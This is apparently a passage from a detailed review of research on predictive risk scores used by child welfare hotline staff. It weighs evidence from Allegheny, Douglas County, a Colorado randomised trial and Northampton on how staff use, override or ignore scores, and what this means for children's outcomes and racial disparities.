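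Haim and Vaithianathan could not compare the morning and afternoon teams before the launch, because the county's timestamps were unreliable and they had no labels to separate the two sets of meetings. They describe the design as difference-in-differences in the abstract, but say in their discussion of limitations that such an estimate is impossible. They relied instead on statistical adjustments for the supervisor, the date and the type of referral, which may not account for every difference between the teams. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the tool.

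The paper's main conclusion is that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and had no effect on high-risk ones. It also reports that more of the families screened in went to a less formal assessment instead of a full investigation. The tables support this only in part:

- In the most heavily adjusted model, using the score went with a screen-in rate about 9 points lower for low-risk and medium-risk referrals. But facilitators, who ran the meetings, chose whether to use the score, and may have used it more for some kinds of referral.
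- A separate analysis of whether the score was available, used or not, suggests a drop of about 4 points for low-risk referrals, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and an increase of about 5 points for high-risk ones.
- For very low-risk referrals, using the score went with more formal investigations and fewer informal assessments, the opposite of the shift that the abstract reports.
- The text at one point attributes the overall result to increased screening of low-risk families, although the estimates beside it are negative.
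- One table links use of the score to fewer repeat referrals within two years, and another to more.

Vaithianathan also leads the centre that built the tool, which gives her an interest in the result. This is less of a concern for the paper's main conclusion, because a developer would hope to find larger effects that last, not small ones that fade. It is more of a concern for the paper's claim that decisions based on the score alone would be better on average than those of staff. That claim rests on how well each predicts removal, the event the model was trained to predict. Overall, the study is weak evidence that a score leads teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk families.

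Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even as facilitators used the tool increasingly often. They give no estimates for separate periods. They suggest that staff may have learned what the model would predict and absorbed it into their own judgement, or may have kept opening the score but paid it less attention. They also consider whether changes in reporting patterns after the pandemic made the score less accurate.

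An agency would need to know whether staff had learned what was useful in the model's predictions or had stopped paying attention to them. The tool would already have provided much of its benefit in the first case, but in the second the agency would be maintaining a tool with little effect. The Douglas County transcripts contain signs of both, because staff there could predict that a family with 29 earlier referrals would score high, but also dismissed scores that surprised them.

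Records of use can show that workers looked at a score, but not how much weight they gave it. In the Colorado trial county, where consulting the tool was voluntary, Grimon and Mills found that teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, and about as often for mid-range scores as for extreme ones. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that an agency may need stronger rules if it wants the tool to have a lasting effect, which raises the question of who should have the final say.

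### Where orange turns red

The western county's screen showed the score with a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". The county never told staff what to do at each level, but they might reasonably have taken red as a recommendation to investigate.

Haim and Vaithianathan tested this with regression discontinuity. The model's raw output is more finely graded than the 20 scores, so the researchers could identify referrals just below and just above each change of colour. Two such referrals have nearly the same predicted risk, but one might appear in orange and the other in red. If staff investigate the red ones much more often, the display is the likely reason. The researchers fitted a separate straight line to the investigation rates on each side of the boundary and measured the gap between the two lines at that point.

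Both the screen-in rate and the rate of formal investigation rose at the step from orange to red. The screen-in rate unexpectedly fell at the step from "very low" to "low". The other two boundaries made no clear difference.

The result at the red boundary fits the Douglas County finding that staff notice extreme scores, but it needs confirmation. With four boundaries and two outcomes, the researchers made eight comparisons. If these were independent and the colours had no effect, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test would be about one in three. The drop at the lowest boundary is hard to explain and might well be noise. The number and label on the screen changed along with the colour, so the study can't separate their effects. It would be useful to check for the same jump in afternoon meetings, where nobody saw the colours, but the researchers don't report doing so.

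### Choosing what staff see

None of these studies randomly varied how the score was displayed, so they can suggest improvements but not prove that any would work. The clearest problem is the 20-point scale, which makes it easy for staff to read a middle score as "don't know". An agency could make the percentage prominent instead, with a sentence such as "about 5 in 100 children with similar records were later removed". With this display, the Douglas County team would have been less likely to read an 8 as "don't know". It could also weaken the effect of high scores, because a 20 in Douglas County corresponded to a 35% chance of removal, which sounds much less alarming than 20 out of 20.

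Allegheny has tried other displays. It first showed the score on a picture of a thermometer. In a survey of screeners for Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 38% had no opinion of the thermometer, and 70% of the rest said it helped to a limited degree or not at all. The county later replaced many of the numbers with labels. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 appears as "high-risk protocol" if there is a child under 16 in the home, and a score of 1 to 12 as "low-risk protocol" if all the children are at least seven. Each label comes with a default decision, which supervisors can override. Only scores from 13 to 17 always appear as numbers.

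A label is easier to act on than a number, but it hides differences within a band and exaggerates those at its edges. Scores of 1 and 12 both appear as low risk, while 17 and 18 look very different. Colours have the same drawback. If staff do respond to red, the choice of where red begins affects which families are more likely to be investigated, so an agency should make that choice as deliberately as it would choose a written rule. Gradual shading would avoid the sudden step but might not catch anyone's attention. Which is better depends on whether the extra investigations at the red boundary help children, which can't be determined from Haim and Vaithianathan's test.

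### When the score appears

If staff see the score first, they may interpret everything the caller said in light of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If they see it last, they may already have committed to a decision. Allegheny's screeners get the score after they have taken the call and entered the details. In the Colorado trial county, teams opened it after hearing the allegation but before settling on a response, whereas Douglas County's teams opened it after reaching an initial view.

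The order of steps in the trial county may have given the score more chance to influence the discussion. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that access to the score drew more attention to family structure and to changes in the family's circumstances. A score can shift attention in this way without reversing an announced decision, but probably only while the discussion is still open. Children's outcomes also improved in that trial, but the two counties differed in many other ways, so timing may not be the reason.

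Agencies still have good reason to ask staff to record their own view before they see the score. This would protect staff's independent judgement, which may be especially valuable for newer staff, and help the agency measure the score's influence. If the agency kept the first view, the score and the final decision on file, as the western county did not, it could see how often staff changed their minds, in which direction, and whether this became rarer over time.

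Workers who write down a view before seeing the score may then defend it. In Douglas County, even teams that had only stated their view aloud rarely gave it up. A lighter version might work better. Each member would privately note a leaning and the main reason for it, and the team would open the score before discussing what to do. If the score and the leanings were far apart, the team could recheck the history before looking for faults in the tool. It could also recheck the history for a few referrals where the score and the leanings agreed, because nobody in Douglas County questioned scores that matched their view. This would have to be quick, because teams there spent less than three minutes on their initial discussion of a typical referral. A two-minute form would use up most of that time.

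## Can workers tell when the score is wrong?

Teams in Douglas County looked for faults in a score only when they disagreed with it, and some of the faults they identified were not real. It is harder to study whether workers recognise a score that really is wrong, because no agency could ethically show staff false scores for real children. Allegheny County did so by accident for about 17 months after its tool went live in August 2016, because a software fault gave the model wrong information about some families. Staff made their decisions without knowing about the fault.

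### Following a score too much or too little

Researchers who study decision tools describe two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when available information shows that it is wrong. It can lead a screener to close a worrying referral because the score is low (an error of omission), or to send an investigator only because the score is high, when everything else about the referral suggests low risk (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than people do.

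*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research and suggests that the task affects whether people more often trust a tool too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Most studies of automation bias come from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where the operator is judging something that is already true. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts of what people will do, where even a good tool is often wrong. Time pressure also encourages people to rely on a tool too much. Hotline staff work quickly but use a forecast of the next two years, so they could plausibly make either mistake.

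How often staff agree with the score does not show which mistake they make. A screener may trust a high score and still screen the family out because an investigator has just visited. Another may think the same score is worthless but screen the family in because of what the caller said.

Agreement with the tool is also a poor measure of how well workers decide. Suppose a tool makes the right recommendation on 90 of 100 referrals, and two workers each follow it 90 times. The first overrides the ten mistakes, so all 100 decisions are right. The second follows the ten mistakes and overrides ten sound recommendations, so only 80 are right.

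### The Allegheny fault

At the time, Allegheny's tool ran two models for every child. One predicted removal within two years if staff screened the referral in, and the other predicted a new referral within two years if they screened it out. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral. A removal score of 18 or more for any child also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

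The main fault was in the database queries that fetched each family's details. Some returned zero when the true value was not zero, so the model could treat a parent with several earlier referrals as having none. After the county discovered and disclosed the problem, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the score staff had seen with a corrected score, recalculated from the right inputs. The two scores also differed in some cases because the facts had changed, for example when staff later identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. The corrected score is still only a prediction and may be wrong about a child.

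Most errors were small, but the score was more often too low than too high. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) report that, among 10,946 referrals on which staff had a choice, the score shown was too low for 53%, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not. Only 41 referrals were flagged by mistake. The fault is therefore a good test of whether staff miss children whom the tool fails to flag, but a poor test of whether false alarms mislead them.

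### What staff did with wrong scores

Staff treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether that score was correct, so they were not simply following the screen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

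The investigations suggest that staff had good reason to act. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the rest. This evidence is not fully independent, because the investigators could also read the family's history.

Scores that were too high had a less consistent effect. Staff screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. There were only a few dozen mistaken flags, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

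The later paper tests these patterns with a logistic regression that controls for the corrected score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Referrals with understated scores had 70% higher odds of being screened in than those with correct scores. Among the referrals that staff screened in, those with understated scores had 2.8 times the odds that the agency would offer services or reopen an earlier case.

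This result is strange because a misleadingly low score should make staff less worried or, at best, make no difference. The errors were probably not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case, so the affected families were probably more worrying in ways that even the corrected score missed. The 70% therefore does not measure how strongly staff corrected the tool, but it does make it unlikely that low scores falsely reassured them.

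The regression hints at automation bias when flags were mistaken. Mistakenly flagged referrals had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in compared with similar referrals whose scores were correct, and the agency seemed less likely to offer services once they were screened in. With 41 cases, the difference in screening did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). The result is still worth taking seriously because the flag was the only part of the display that made disagreement harder.

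A more basic problem with the evidence on low scores is that staff who never looked at the tool would also have screened in more of the families with long histories. To rule this out, the researchers point to a change in decisions after the tool was introduced. According to the later paper, the share of referrals screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those that met the conditions for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. Staff therefore seem to have used the tool, at least to some extent.

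But most of the referrals that should have displayed a flag did not, and staff screened these in about as often as the flagged ones. The flag is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many of the unflagged referrals still showed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. There is strong evidence that staff did not follow scores blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised particular scores as wrong.

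### What staff could check

Suppose a mother has five earlier referrals, but the software's query finds none and the screen shows a score of 8. The screener has already read the file and seen all five referrals. She only needs to give the file more weight than the score, which she can do without knowing that the software is broken.

Allegheny's staff could correct this kind of error because they still had access to the call and the administrative records, which contained the right information. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the results. They also note that many screeners had learned to read the records before there was a score, so staff hired later may be worse at catching such errors.

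A list of the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, since "earlier referrals: 0" would look odd beside a file that records five. But the list might also have convinced staff that they did not need to open the file, and they would then have repeated the model's mistake. Showing the inputs only after staff have read the history might solve this problem, though nobody has tested it.

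Wrong inputs are also easier to catch than wrong predictions. If the data about a family are correct but the score is still wrong, no record shows the screener the mistake. She may know something relevant from the call, but she can't be sure that it matters more than the patterns behind the score. The Allegheny fault provides little evidence about how well staff handle wrong predictions made from correct data. The researchers also don't report that any screener noticed the fault, so an agency can't leave monitoring to the people who use the tool.

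### Staff compared with the score alone

Overrides can correct mistakes, but they can also introduce bias if staff give some families the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign of this in Allegheny. After the county adopted the tool, staff screened in more of the referrals that met the conditions for a flag, for both Black and white children. Among these referrals, the screen-in rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

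The later paper finds that a higher score raised the chance of an investigation by about as much for Black children as for others. But staff were more likely to screen in Black children than other children with the same score, before and after the tool was introduced.

Fogliato and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the county had investigated the same share of referrals but chosen them purely by score. It would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. The actual figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. Using the score alone, the county would also have screened in 65% of referrals from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were below the poverty line, compared with 54% elsewhere. Staff actually screened in 58% and 57%, respectively.

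Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison using corrected scores for 51,750 child-referrals from August 2016 to May 2018. Their hypothetical policy screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the point where the display changed from medium to high risk. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under this policy, compared with nine for staff using the tool.

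The table shows how staff decisions turned one gap into the other. All figures are percentages of the children in each group.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone would screen in | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Staff screened out despite a high score | −22.3 | −17.6 |
| Staff screened in despite a lower score | +13.1 | +19.5 |
| Staff actually screened in | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The paper prints 29.5% instead of 19.5% for white children in the third row, but only 19.5% fits its totals.

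The gap was narrower with staff at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The choice of 15 as the cut-off still matters, because the score-only policy's gap there was the second largest in that range. Fogliato and colleagues held the share of investigations constant and found a gap of 15 points, which is probably a fairer comparison than 20 points.

### Why the gap narrowed

Cheng and colleagues drew on the same 13 interviews and office visits as Kawakami and colleagues to explain the difference. Staff said they weighed the whole referral, adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses, and discussed difficult cases with one another.

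A referral about a mother of four scored 11, which the screener considered low. The caller alleged drug use, some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and there were concerns about their teeth. The screener recommended an investigation, but said one or two of these problems alone would not have been enough. In another case, a score of 20 reflected a family's many earlier referrals and heavy use of public mental health services. The screener wanted to screen out the referral because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve little.

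Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. Black families have more such contact on average, so giving it less weight would tend to narrow the racial gap. Five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had affected a report. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

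This account is reasonable, but the interviews can't establish that it is right. They took place in July 2021, at least three years after the decisions in question and after the county had replaced the model. The researchers also showed staff the figures on disparities before asking for their thoughts, which encourages people to find reasons for a result they have just seen. Some of the staff's beliefs about the tool were also doubtful. According to county documentation cited by Cheng and colleagues, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits.

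The table also contains some evidence against this account. If staff mainly corrected scores that were unfairly high for Black families, they should have overridden high scores more often for Black children than for white children. They overrode 31% of the high scores for Black children (22.3 out of 71.0) and 35% of those for white children (17.6 out of 50.9). They also overrode lower scores in favour of investigating more often for Black children (45%) than for white children (40%). The flag may explain part of the difference at high scores, because it made overriding harder and more of the Black children had it. Even so, the figures do not suggest that staff gave Black families more benefit of the doubt.

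The gap narrowed mainly because staff disagreed with the score so often. If they had overridden scores at random, at the same overall rates and without regard to race, the gap would have been about five points, smaller than the actual nine. Deciding whether to investigate each family by coin toss would have removed it entirely. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference in scores may reflect real differences in children's needs, in which case closing the gap could leave some children without help. A narrower gap may benefit families who would otherwise face an unnecessary investigation, but it doesn't show that staff chose the right families to investigate.

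### Did staff pay for it in accuracy?

Cheng and colleagues also compared accuracy, using outcomes close to those the models predicted. They counted a decision to screen in as right if the agency removed the child within two years or received another referral within two months, and a decision to screen out as right if neither happened. By this measure, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%.

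The comparison is flawed because the decision affects the outcome. If staff screened out a child who would have been screened in based on the score, removal became less likely, and the score may look wrong for that reason alone. Staff also objected to the outcomes used, and some pointed out that children enter foster care for reasons other than abuse, such as conflict with a parent.

The measure also favours doing nothing. Most children had neither outcome, even at high scores. Only 35.5% of those with a score of 20 had either one. Judging from the paper's tables, an agency that never investigated anyone would have been counted as right for nearly four children in five, far more than either the staff or the score. A difference of 4.5 points on this measure is therefore weak evidence about who makes better decisions.

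The result did not survive a change of data in any case. In April 2022 the county sent the researchers a new dataset and recommended different rules for excluding referrals. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the numbers in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, with 35,697 child-referrals instead of 51,750:

| | Original analysis | Extended analysis |
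|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The difference between the two gaps barely changed, but staff now appeared slightly more accurate than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

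The new data also weaken the case for the cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues had chosen it partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. In the extended analysis, it would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff screened in about 47%. This may help explain the reversal on accuracy, because the measure gives better results when fewer families are investigated. It also complicates the comparison of racial gaps, which tend to shrink in percentage points as investigations become rarer. Staff decisions were still moderately more even when compared by ratio, which is less sensitive to this. Black children were 1.16 times as likely as white children to be screened in by staff, and would have been 1.36 times as likely under the score alone.

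### How far the Allegheny results apply

Nobody in Allegheny proposed the score-only policy. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with it "purely theoretical" and prefer to compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement. It also lists Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan among the tool's developers, so they have a stake in how people judge it.

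Their objection is fair if the question is whether the county should have adopted the tool. But the score-only comparison is more relevant to an agency deciding how much freedom to give its staff. Cheng and colleagues note that critics fear a future agency might automate screening to save money. Requiring staff to get permission to override a flag is already a small step toward that.

All these figures come from the tool's first version. In November 2018 the county introduced a new version, which no longer predicted repeat referrals or used data on public benefits. Staff may override its scores differently, and the score-only gap may have changed.

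Research in other fields is less encouraging. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people generally cannot oversee such tools reliably. Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges' overrides widened the gap between Black and white defendants, partly because judges set aside low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. A study of sentencing in Maryland by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) is closer to the Allegheny one because it also used accidental errors, in this case recommended sentences that officials had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high.

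Allegheny's staff showed almost the reverse pattern. They were good at looking past scores that were too low, but may have given in to some mistaken flags. According to Green, the county argued that the tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. The evidence from the fault gives that argument decent support where a low score might have led staff to miss a child in danger, but much less where a mistaken flag might have sent an investigator to a family that did not need one.

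## Do decisions and outcomes improve when staff have a score?

The Allegheny fault showed that staff can look past a bad score, but not whether giving staff a score makes children better off. Testing that requires comparing similar families whose cases staff decide with and without a score. Grimon and Mills created these two groups at random in their Colorado county, then used hospital records to track the children. Their study is the best evidence so far that a score can help children. Other researchers have run trials in Douglas County and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, or compared decisions before and after a tool was introduced.

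### Splitting the Colorado families

The first time a household came up during the trial, software assigned it at random to have its scores shown or hidden. Teams looked up every referral in the tool, so the routine was nearly the same for both groups. For the control group, the screen showed no score and the note-taker wrote "No Score". A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Because households split and re-form, the software tied the assignment to the mother.

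Keeping each family's assignment the same across meetings mattered because children had an average of 2.2 referrals during the trial. If the software had instead chosen at random, with equal odds, whether to show the score at each meeting, a family's score would have had a 75% chance of appearing at least once in two meetings and an 88% chance in three. Staff would have seen scores for many control families, and any benefit to those families would have hidden part of the tool's effect.

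The final sample had 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills compared all the children whose scores were available to the team with all those whose scores were not, whether or not the team looked at the available scores. Their results therefore measure the effect of offering staff a score. The effect of using one is probably somewhat larger.

### Fewer hospital visits

For each child, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. To combine the six counts into a "harm index", they subtracted the control group's average m from each count x, divided by the control group's standard deviation s, and took the mean:

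h = (1/6) × [(x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + (x₆ − m₆)/s₆]

They then rescaled h so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives a rare kind of visit, such as one with a diagnosis of maltreatment, the same weight as a common one.

| Hospital visits per child | Control group | Change with score available | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
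| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| **Harm index** | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. For injuries, the estimate is about 13 visits per 100 children instead of 17. The index is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations.

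A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is small for any one child but sizeable for a tool that only gives staff a score at a meeting. Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than children it did not remove. The average benefit was about 11% of that difference.

Much of the benefit seems to have gone to the children who were worst off. In the control group, 1.5% of children were among the 1% of the whole sample with the most harm, compared with about 0.6% of children whose scores were available (p = 0.004), a difference of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis in advance, but they use it to estimate the tool's value. At a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child, 20 fewer cases would save $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. The full saving depends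 on the tool having prevented all of the maltreatment these children would have suffered. Many may have been victims already, but even a quarter of the saving would cover the tool's cost.

### How firm is the result?

Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes before the trial but not a way of combining them. They chose the index later, which leaves some chance that they happened to pick one that gave a favourable result. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. The weakest result, a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.100, came from counting each visit once even if it fell into several categories.

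There were also problems with the random assignment. The developers' software overwrote the original assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills dropped. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group partway through the trial. If none of those 80 had made any of the hospital visits in the index, the estimated effect would shrink to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101). That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a small change in the data could make the result no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

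Grimon and Mills ran several checks for false positives. The team tried and failed to open the score for 11% of the children whose scores should have been available. These children did about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the benefit comes from seeing the score. But this group was small, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the main one. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall, so families do not seem to have stopped going to hospital.

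They also checked whether the scores harmed the control group, since a team that spends its effort on some families might neglect others. Control children did no worse on days when more of a team's families had scores, although this estimate is also imprecise.

In the agency's own records, the tool had no detectable effect on removals or new referrals. The trial was far too small to settle the question for removals, because it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change. New referrals fell by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

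The trial is fairly good evidence of a small average benefit. The evidence would be much stronger if a second county repeated the trial with the harm index fixed in advance.

### Choosing different families

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not the teams had the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. If the tool helped, it must have done so mainly by changing which families the teams chose at each level of risk.

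Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom teams screened out. Suppose 10 of every 100 children will come to harm unless someone investigates, and a team can investigate 30. A team choosing at random would find three of the ten and leave seven among the 70 it screened out. A team that found five of the ten would leave five. Since the agency does not investigate the 70, less harm among them means the team screened out safer children. Random assignment rules out the other obvious explanation, that one group of families was safer from the start.

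With the score available, screened-out children later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than screened-out children in the control group. The difference falls just short of the 5% threshold, but two other tests point the same way:

- Investigators found injuries on about 11% of screened-in children when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Investigators did not have the score themselves, so they had no obvious reason to look harder.
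- Among children with scores of 16 to 20, unaided teams had tended to investigate those with *less* recent hospital harm and screen out those with more. With the score, this difference disappeared, even though the teams could not see medical records.

The second result is striking because the children all had high scores, so the score alone could not have helped the teams much in choosing which of them to visit. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the past freed staff to think about what had changed and whether another visit would help.

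The meeting notes modestly support this explanation. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059), and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). The researchers also trained a model to predict from the topics in the notes whether the team had the score. Its AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the discussions changed a little at most. Word counts also can't show whether the reasoning improved.

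The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and in cases the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. It fell by about 0.3 for children with a related hospital visit in the previous six months. In the remaining cases, the effect was close to zero. This fits the idea that the score saves staff effort where there is most to think about. But harm was also higher among these children to begin with, so it had more room to fall.

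The trial cannot show how much the score itself mattered. Opening the tool may have helped partly by reminding teams to consider the family's history. If so, a simple prompt might achieve some of the same benefit for much less money. The trial could have tested this with a third group of families whose teams got the reminder without the score.

### Would the score alone have done as well?

Complementarity also requires that staff with the score do better than the score alone, but the trial compared them only with staff who didn't have the score. The law didn't allow a group whose cases were decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one.

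The researchers ranked the children in the control group by score and imagined that the agency had investigated the top 30%. This sorts the children into four groups. The numbers below show roughly how many of every 100 children would fall into each group if staff decisions were unrelated to the score, which is close to what happened in the control group.

| | Score would screen in | Score would screen out |
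|---|---|---|
| **Staff screened in** | 9 children: outcome known | 21 children: assumed no worse off without the investigation |
| **Staff screened out** | 21 children: outcome depends on how much an investigation helps | 49 children: outcome known |

Where staff and score agree, the records already contain the outcome. For the children whom only the score would have investigated, Grimon and Mills subtracted an assumed benefit R from each child's actual harm index y, stopping at the lowest possible value L:

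simulated harm = max(y − R, L)

They repeated the calculation for a range of values of R. They assumed that removing the investigation would not harm the children whom only staff had investigated.

These assumptions heavily favour the score. They imply that adding an investigation can only help a child and that dropping one does no harm, so in this simulation the score alone can't do worse than unaided staff, whatever its real effect. The result is best read as an upper limit on what the score could have achieved.

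Staff with the tool did slightly better than the best case for a score-only policy at any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well at larger ones. On child harm, however, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills write that people and algorithm together outperformed either alone, but the trial directly supports only the comparison with unaided staff. It is plausible that they also outperformed the algorithm alone, because a real score-only policy would probably fall short of its best case, but the trial does not prove this.

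A second exercise tested whether teams should have followed the score a little more often. Among screened-out children with a score of 20, later harm averaged about 0.1 standard deviations above the mean when teams had the score, compared with almost 0.6 when they did not. The difference is uncertain (p = 0.070), but it suggests that teams with the score were already finding many of the children whom a rule to investigate every child who scored 20 would have caught.

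### Two other trials

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran the Douglas County trial, the source of the meeting transcripts in which staff seldom changed their minds. They randomised by team and day, so a family reported again was randomised again, and many control families had later referrals decided with a score. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often teams investigated, but it was too small to detect effects on children. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the result from the larger Colorado county.

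In the 14-month Northampton trial, Baron and colleagues tested a score later in the process, when supervisors choose which investigations need closer scrutiny. The score led to more placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later referrals for maltreatment. They found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

When the county commissioned the tool, The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* described its output as the long-term likelihood of involvement with child welfare. The tool was originally meant for screening calls.

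The fall in later referrals is encouraging but hard to interpret. A child in foster care no longer lives with the adults whom a neighbour or teacher might report, so extra placements would reduce referrals even if they did nothing else for the child. The result would be more convincing if referrals also fell among children who stayed at home with extra services. Hospital records like those in Colorado would also help to interpret the fall.

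High scores led to more intervention in Northampton but not in Colorado, perhaps because staff used them at different stages. At the Colorado hotline, a high score can't override the legal test for an investigation. Cases in Northampton have already passed screening, so a supervisor can respond to a high score by asking for more work on the case. If this is the reason, a score may influence decisions more directly during an investigation than at the hotline, and may do more harm when it is wrong.

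### Allegheny before and after

Allegheny never randomised use of its tool, so researchers have compared decisions before and after its introduction in August 2016. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University did the first such study for Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). They used interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. With this method, anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

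Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions, but their evidence on children's welfare was less clear. An early effect of the tool also partly faded, as later happened in the western county where only morning teams had scores. In the Colorado trial, the benefit was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample. The trial found no benefit for the last quarter, but the hospital records ended soon after those children entered, so there was little time for a difference to appear.

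Rittenhouse and colleagues used data from a longer period, 2010 to 2020, and calculated scores for referrals made before the tool existed. More than half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child, so the county is far better suited to studying racial gaps than the Colorado county. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Among referrals with the same score, the gap was 6 percentage points.

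After the county began using the tool, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap among referrals with the same score shrank by 3.1 points. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, which the county screens in by default.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a second comparison to check that the removal gap was not already closing for some other reason. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse whatever the score, so the tool could not have affected the decision to investigate them. Subtracting any change in the racial gap among those referrals gave a similar result. The county had deleted the comparison records from before 2015, so this check covered fewer years.

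They also report fewer mistakes for both races. Staff screened out fewer children whom the agency later removed from their homes, mainly among high-risk referrals. They also screened in fewer children whom the agency did not later remove, mainly among lower-risk referrals. This evidence is weaker than the finding on gaps, because the decision to investigate itself affects the chance of removal.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports larger reductions, including an 83% cut in the screening gap among only the highest-risk referrals and a 73% cut in the removal gap among only those referrals that staff had screened in. The 2026 paper's figures for all the referrals it studied are a better guide to the tool's overall effect.

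### Investigations in 121 counties

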